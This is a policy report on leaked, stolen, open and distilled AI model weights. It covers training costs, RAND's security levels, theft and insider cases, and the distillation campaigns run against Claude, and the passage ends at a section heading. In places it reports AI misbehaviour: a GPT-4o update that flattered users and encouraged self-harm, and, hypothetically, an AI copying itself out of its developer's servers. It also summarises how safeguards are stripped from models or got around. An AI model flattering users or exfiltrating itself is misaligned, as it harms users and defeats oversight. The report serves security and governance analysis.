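# Leaked, stolen and open AI model weights: can capability that has spread to small actors be taken back?

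## Model weights and the assumption that few actors hold them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that fix how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so how it behaves. A developer starts with roughly random values and runs the model over a very large amount of text and other data, while a program adjusts the values after every batch until the model predicts the data well. The result is an ordinary computer file. Anyone with the file, enough hardware and some freely available software can run the model without further help from the company that trained it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, classes weights as a system's core intellectual property and operating logic, and lists replication of the model among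 the results of theft.

Many scenarios of the world after advanced AI assume that a few companies or governments hold the most capable models and can therefore decide, alone or together, what happens with them. But employees leak model weights, intruders steal them, and some companies publish them. If small groups get copies, can anyone take the capability back?

### Expensive to make, nearly free to copy

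Training produces a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model for each request. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes training as a one-time, capital-intensive job that takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of high-end chips, which have to exchange terabytes of data per second. Inference is much less demanding, and a suitably compressed model of up to about 70 billion weights runs on a single device.

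Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

People often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. In the number format Denain and Wu use, the H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. They assume that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that peak during the main phase of training and pay $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At a quarter of peak speed and $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 47 days.

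*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of whether countries can build their own AI, estimates that training programmes for 2026 frontier models (the most capable at the time) cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Owning a 100,000-chip cluster rather than renting it costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a far higher projection of $5 billion to $10 billion per model by 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found in a 2024 study that the cost of the final training run had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and concluded that frontier training would soon be too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations.

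The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23 and 12 per cent of research computing spending.

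Someone who copies the weights skips all of that. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is a 70-gigabyte file, and one with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. The copy is exactly as good as the original. A stolen blueprint still leaves the thief needing a factory, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. (Running a very large model does take serious hardware, but the holder can rent it by the hour.)

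### Controlling access and controlling copies

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users can reach the model only through the developer's service, so the developer fully controls the points of access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts it. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model for everyone at once, or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The common label "open-source" overstates how open these models are, because developers usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the models from scratch. Outsiders can still run and alter them, which is what matters for this report.

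In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that no such reversal was possible for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which users download more than three million times a month.

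A larger test of withdrawal came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the bar extended to non-citizens at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

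During those weeks Anthropic also tested weaker models and found that they could identify the software flaws that had prompted the order. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series with downloadable weights. No order to a developer could have switched off the copies of such a model on other people's machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the Fable 5 order and argues more generally that developers lose control of open weights on publication, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

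A closed developer can also decide not to release a model at all. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. But a developer that keeps the weights can respond after a jailbreak, whereas users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reports that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, undoes current tamper-resistance methods within minutes using a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that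 people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also notes that the host of a closed model can push a correction to every user, while the maker of an open one depends on people choosing to install it.

Controlling copies is therefore quite different from controlling access. A developer can control access by itself, on its own systems. To control copies, someone has to find every holder and then act on machines that belong to other people, perhaps in other countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, conclude that nobody can recall every existing copy of a published model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among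 the five properties that set open-weight models apart. Licences don't give developers this control either. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects.

In this report, an uncontrolled copy is any copy of a model's weights that its developer can no longer monitor or switch off, however it got out. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, similarly uses "proliferation" for free release, leakage and theft in *AI governance challenges part 3*, because it considers the spread irreversible in each case. Once a closed model's weights leak, it is in the same position as an open one, except that fewer people may have the file.

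### What the scenarios assume

A small actor is a person, group, firm or minor state that could not train a frontier model itself. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so most hospitals and most terrorist groups are small actors. Some companies are harder to classify. MiniMax, for example, trains its own models but spends about $141 million a year on research computing, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. A settlement is the lasting arrangement, imposed or agreed, that a scenario relies on to keep dangerous AI under control.

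The assumption of concentrated capability is that only a few identifiable actors hold models able to do great harm, and that this stays true for as long as the settlement lasts. In a scenario with a dominant leader, such as *AI 2027*, one company or state gets so far ahead that it can set terms for the rest of the world. Its lead gives it power only over rivals it can identify and outmatch, so the scenario depends on few unknown actors already being able to do serious damage. In a treaty scenario, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety organisation, governments agree to limit AI development and to check one another's compliance. The checks work on known developers and data centres, so the scenario depends on dangerous models not already being in use elsewhere.

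The assumption is usually justified by cost. Cost is a good reason to think that few actors can *train* a frontier model, but the scenarios depend on few actors being able to *run* one. That also requires every closed developer to keep its weights secret.

### The argument against them

The case against such scenarios has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some copies of dangerous models get out of their developers' control.
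2. A copy gives a small actor dangerous ability.
3. That ability stays dangerous.
4. Nobody can recall it.

Therefore the settlement is less stable than the scenario depicts.

Recall here means ending small actors' practical use of a capability they already have, even if some copies of the files survive. The conclusion is also comparative, so a settlement might be less stable than its designers think and still hold.

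All four premises have to be true of the same copy. A weak model that leaks and a powerful one that stays secure do not together make a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. All four are then true with probability 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, so a person could find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. But the risk accumulates over time, which matters because a settlement has to last. If the chance of a dangerous copy escaping is 5 per cent a year, it reaches 64 per cent over twenty years (1 − 0.95^20).

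The argument does not cover two related risks. First, a small actor might one day train its own dangerous model as costs fall. Denain and Wu suggest that followers who learn what works from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost, though with data on only three companies they call the evidence inconclusive. The remedy would be to control chips and training runs, and keeping weights secret would not help much. Second, an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's servers. The problem would then be what the system does on its own, and it would arise even if no human outsider wanted the weights. The argument does cover distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the new model's ability comes from someone else's model, whose developer cannot switch off the result.

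The weights of dangerous models would stay with their developers if every developer secured them against thieves and its own staff, blocked distillation, and declined to publish. One failure is enough to let a copy out. The danger also extends beyond companies with closed models, because open-weight developers reach similar capability after a lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only after showing that it is safe, but they also observe that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Theft by a major power adds one holder, which is not a small actor, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that the stolen model could then leak more widely.

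A leaked or stolen model might be of little use to its holder. The developer could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learned it. The UK AI Security Institute, with academic partners, found such filtering more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere, including a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. They leave open whether it can help with hacking, where the harmful and defensive skills are nearly the same. The holder might also lack the hardware to run the model at a useful scale, or the laboratory, materials and practical skill to act on its advice. Or the model might offer no more than people can already get from weaker models, as Anthropic found for the technique that prompted the Fable 5 order.

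A capability that is dangerous when a model leaks could become harmless later if defenders find and patch the flaws the model can exploit, build up vaccines and detection against the weapons it can help design, or use newer models that outclass it. These defences have to reach the people who need them in time, because a hospital that hasn't patched its systems can still be attacked with last year's model.

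Recall could succeed without anyone tracking down the files. Weights can't be run without chips, so controlling the hardware or the cloud services that run large models might end most practical use, no matter who has a copy. Halting downloads would slow the spread, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer could also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Ordinary users would switch, but someone who wants the harmful version has no reason to.

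## Theft and insider leaks of model weights

A developer that doesn't publish its weights can still lose them to an intruder, an employee or a careless customer. The risk depends on who wants the weights and how much effort the developer has put into protecting them.

### Attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary for discussing the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which RAND wrote to give companies and governments a shared way to describe how secure a model is. The researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques for getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into the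 building. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 against real targets. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a well-guarded server is little help if there is a second copy of the weights on an unguarded one.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

| Class | Who | Team and time | Budget | Matching level |
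|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
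| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate, but they start with legitimate access. RAND grouped insiders and crime syndicates together because defending against either takes about the same investment.

Nearly every small actor belongs to the first three classes, so a developer at SL3 can probably keep its weights from criminals, terrorists and its own disgruntled staff. Most small actors would get the weights only if a state stole them and then lost them. North Korea is an exception. It counts as a small actor because it couldn't train a frontier model, but RAND cites an estimate that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

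By RAND's definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 is only likely to stop the matching class of attacker, and for SL5 this can only "plausibly" be claimed. Attackers also try more than once. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten of these targeted one developer, whose defences had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each. The chance of at least one success would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10).

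At security level 2 (SL2), the developer keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, it gives fewer people access to them, requires those people to use software that makes copying harder, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL3 needs two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

SL4 also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because weights are large. A two-terabyte model is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A thief could copy it in under five hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days through a device that lets out one megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They may have disagreed because the effect on legitimate use depends on its scale.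 One megabit per second carries only about 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of text each second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, unless the developer spreads the service over many rooms with such devices and guards a copy of the weights in each.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights must be limited to a few tens of people at most, which some insisted on and others thought unnecessary.

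### Security in 2026

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It thought nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has participants from frontier developers, government and data-centre companies. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that they could put it in place within six months of deciding to.

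*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was released in March as a first draft, version 0.1. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Its main design is a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed code may run. Physical limits on outgoing data protect the weights even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers must go by encrypted drive, which could rule out training a model across several sites.

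Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips lack some of the protections their draft requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of the chip's memory depends on a separate processor, and the security claims for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. They also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state.

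The design suits a company that uses its best model internally for AI research, which is the main case the draft addresses. A public service is harder to protect because customers must be able to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models, with limited connectivity and fixed software as the trade-off.

Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI research becomes automated, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of its project. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, several of the researchers behind RAND's framework argue that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top state's priority operations. They blame incentives, since a company bears only a fraction of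 the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security when they don't.

The companies' own commitments have been modest. IFP criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete measures at a comparable threshold. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it announced protections against criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target it. This is roughly RAND's SL3 without the hardest insider cases.

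A test in September 2026 suggests that even SL3 is not a safe assumption. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were doing security testing, and International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that they reached the company's private code. That is still far from reaching the weights, which a careful developer keeps behind further barriers. But a team of three falls between OC2 and OC3 by headcount, and RAND had warned that its estimates of what each class could do were for 2024 and might change. A capable model does part of the work that used to require a larger team. Defenders have the same models, but IFP expects them to be slower adopters because they have to test and coordinate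 changes that an attacker can simply try.

A frontier developer today can probably stop most criminals from stealing its model weights, though with less margin than in 2024. It probably can't stop a leading state that makes the theft a priority. *AI 2027* makes a similar judgement, and in its scenario China steals the weights of the leading American model.

### Documented losses

RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited the spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a leak from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

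In the Mistral case, an anonymous user uploaded an unexplained model to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and testers found that it came close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. No one had to break into the company. RAND treats installation on a customer's own machines as one of five settings in which a developer must protect its weights, and this is the setting where the developer has the least influence. (The damage was small, since Mistral was already publishing the weights of other models.)

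The best-documented insider case concerns trade secrets at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. The prosecutors' list of trade secrets does not include model weights. Ding was secretly negotiating with one Chinese technology company and founding another, and he pitched investors an AI supercomputer he would base on Google's designs. He moved the documents onto his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

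In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the theft verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese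 entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

This case is worrying because a feeble effort was enough to take two thousand pages from one of the world's best-defended companies over almost a year. The sentence is also worrying, because it was less than a tenth of the ten-year maximum for a single count and is unlikely to deter anyone with an offer of a senior job at a foreign company.

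No confirmed theft of a frontier closed model's weights is publicly known as of December 2026. The large-scale campaigns that US agencies described in September used distillation, which does not copy the weights (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

The lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring about open leaks than about theft by states. Both of the leaks RAND cited became known because somebody posted the files for anyone to download. A frontier model that circulated in the same way would attract attention within days, so it's fairly safe to say that none is circulating openly. A state that stole weights would keep quiet. RAND reports that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of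 had never become public. Someone who put the chance that a state already holds stolen frontier weights at 30 per cent, and thought that 80 per cent of such thefts would stay secret, should lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.94) after hearing of no theft.

### Weights and know-how

Ding took know-how, which behaves differently from weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to know-how, with advice from twenty experts. The paper defines "algorithmic insights" as techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to train a model or clean its data.

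A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the 2024 report. Six are new and exist mainly because people can communicate insights. These include drawing an employee out with questions, learning what former employees remember of their work, and glancing at somebody's screen. Some of the most valuable insights can also be stated very briefly. The experts thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a two-terabyte file for months would let a page of text through in a fraction of a second.

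Protecting insights therefore disrupts ordinary work much more. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe travel restrictions, a ban on remote work, and separate compartments that researchers may not move between. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so such rules would slow the research they protect. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and accept level 2 for its insights.

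In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

Weights matter much more to small actors than training methods do, because a thief can use them without doing any research. Training a model with a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers, which a small actor by definition lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such a thief could still sell the method to someone who has them.

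Some insights apply after training, such as better ways to fine-tune a model, prompt it or connect it to other software. These are cheap to use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they could let a small team, or even one person, get more out of a model that anybody can download.

The other complication is that small actors could benefit from stolen methods even if nobody stole any weights, because a company that learned the methods could use them to train an open-weight model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A company that suddenly learned two years of a leader's unpublished methods could in principle match the leader with a ninth of the computing. On the figures given earlier for a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would cut the cost from about $225 million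 to $25 million. The real saving would be smaller, because much of the progress is already public and the company would need time to apply the rest.

### From a state to everyone else

If developers reach SL3 and stop there, states become the likeliest thieves. How would small actors then get hold of the weights?

A state that steals a frontier model has good reasons to guard it. It stole the weights to catch up with a rival or get ahead of others, and a leak would give the same advantage to every other country and to its domestic enemies. It could also run the model for years without anyone else seeing the weights. If states reliably guarded stolen models, small actors would gain nothing from these thefts.

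States do lose their secrets, however. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts traced to the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the world's most capable organisations at stealing and keeping secrets. On 14 April 2017 the group released its most damaging batch, which included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

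On 12 May, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. According to RAND, it affected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya followed in late June, starting in Ukraine. It combined the leaked tools with other ways of spreading, so it could also reach patched computers on the same network as an unpatched one. It destroyed data and made no serious attempt to collect ransoms. RAND cites an estimate that it cost more than $10 billion in total.

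The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military. So the most harmful users of the leaked tools were also states, and only North Korea counts as a small actor. Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but they caused far less harm than the two states.

The case shows that a leading intelligence agency can lose its most sensitive tools, that strangers can put them to use within a month, and that nobody can then take them back. Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, but many analysts suspected Russian intelligence. If they were right, a state obtained a rival's secret tools and chose to publish them, presumably to embarrass the rival. A state that stole a model's weights could likewise publish them to ruin the business of the company that trained the model, and might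 be tempted to if it had fallen too far behind to profit from the model itself. This is speculation, but the argument that a state would guard stolen weights leaves out this motive.

Model weights also differ from hacking tools in how they can be stolen. Whenever an agency uses a hacking tool, a copy ends up on the target's computer, where the victim can capture it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's tools, and suggested that the group had picked them up from an NSA attack. A model's weights can stay in one building while users receive only its answers. The weights are also a much larger file than a hacking tool, so copying them is easier to notice.

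The large size of model weights does not fully protect them from insiders. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016, had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades, according to prosecutors. Many frontier models would fit in 50 terabytes, and he worked during those years among people whose job was to protect secrets.

The strongest reason to expect stolen weights to spread eventually is that most of a frontier model's value comes from wide use. A state that kept a stolen model within a single intelligence unit could protect it about as well as it protects anything. But to use the model widely, it would have to share it with its armed forces, contractors and favoured companies, and an insider at any of these sites could leak it. Some of the companies might also publish their own models with abilities drawn from the stolen one.

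Stolen weights might spread long after the theft. The NSA had reportedly been using the hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years when it leaked, and the tool was still devastating because so many computers still had the flaw it exploited. But if a stolen model leaked after five years, much better models would be available.

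## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

Someone can copy some of a closed model's abilities without getting past the developer's security to steal its weights. They can use the same service as other customers, ask a great many questions and train another model on the answers. This is known as distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student.

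### How distillation works

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The copier sends questions to the model being copied, called the teacher, and collects its answers. The copier then trains another model, called the student, on the pairs of questions and answers. The student learns to answer those questions much as the teacher did. If the questions are varied enough, it also improves on similar questions it has never seen.

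*DistillGuard* (2026) traces the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. In a language model, these are the chances it gives to each possible next word. A teacher might put 60 per cent on "doctor", 30 per cent on "nurse" and almost nothing on "banana", and the student would learn from all of those numbers. Someone copying through a commercial service usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so each answer carries less information.

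Even so, a copier may not need many answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and had a cheaper model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, 5,000 answers would cost $250.

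Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. According to the legal research group LawAI, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

### What the student learns

Narrow skills transfer well. *D-Skill* (October 2026) tests a variant in which a program compares how the teacher and student models handle the same tasks, then writes instructions aimed at the student's weaknesses. Across several pairs of models, this closed 83 to 89 per cent of the gap between student and teacher on spreadsheet tasks, 85 to 95 per cent on simulated household tasks, and 75 to 88 per cent on chess puzzles. One spreadsheet test used two OpenAI models of the same generation, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the gap was smaller than it would be for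 a much weaker student. But the resulting document is even easier to share than weights.

Copying all of a model's abilities is harder than copying one. *ReAD* (May 2026) distilled one ability at a time and measured the effect on the others. Larger budgets kept improving the chosen ability, but by less and less, and other abilities got worse. This is an obstacle for a company that wants a general rival to Claude or GPT, but much less of one for a small actor who wants a model for only one purpose.

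Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that, in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the student model learns general reasoning, which helps with nearly everything. *ReAD*, by contrast, found losses in abilities other than the one targeted. Both results may be right, because long worked solutions to varied problems probably teach more general habits than drilling a single skill does.

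According to Anthropic, a model's safeguards do not transfer to a copy trained on its outputs. This is unsurprising, since whoever makes the copy wants the original's useful answers and has good reason to discard its refusals.

### What the copier still needs

The copier needs a capable student model to start with. Suppose that a large campaign collects 151 million exchanges, the largest count Anthropic has published, at 2,000 tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training the base version of its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as many. The student gets most of its knowledge of the world from this base training. As Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains, distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong base model and a system close to the frontier. A small actor can skip the base training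 by downloading an open-weight base model.

The copier also needs more computing power than training on the teacher's outputs alone would take. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that developers mostly use distilled data as a "cold start", and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. In that stage the student attempts problems with checkable answers, and a program strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The student has to generate a great many attempts, which takes a lot of chips. Where no automatic check exists, the teacher can supply the reward signal by grading answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric.

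Finally, a copier who wants to stay near the frontier needs continued access, because a student model learns nothing from improvements made to the teacher after it answered. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a White House memo of April 2026, Kratsios expected companies that build on distillation to struggle as developers get better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Shanghai researchers had warned that heavy reliance on distillation would make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

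### The campaigns on record

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways to bypass OpenAI's access restrictions and were collecting its models' outputs.

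Anthropic then reported larger numbers. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September Anthropic published counts for five companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
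|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Alibaba's September total is more than five times the June figure. Either the campaign grew a great deal after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic had at first seen only a small part of it.

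The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

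Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first well-known reasoning model. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. The list is therefore weak evidence about the original R1, though it may be accurate for DeepSeek's later work.

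The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). By then, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks because of the June shutdown. If the agencies are right, Moonshot trained on a new frontier model's answers within weeks of its release, and must have done so late in K3's development, using a base model it had already built.

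### How much distillation explains

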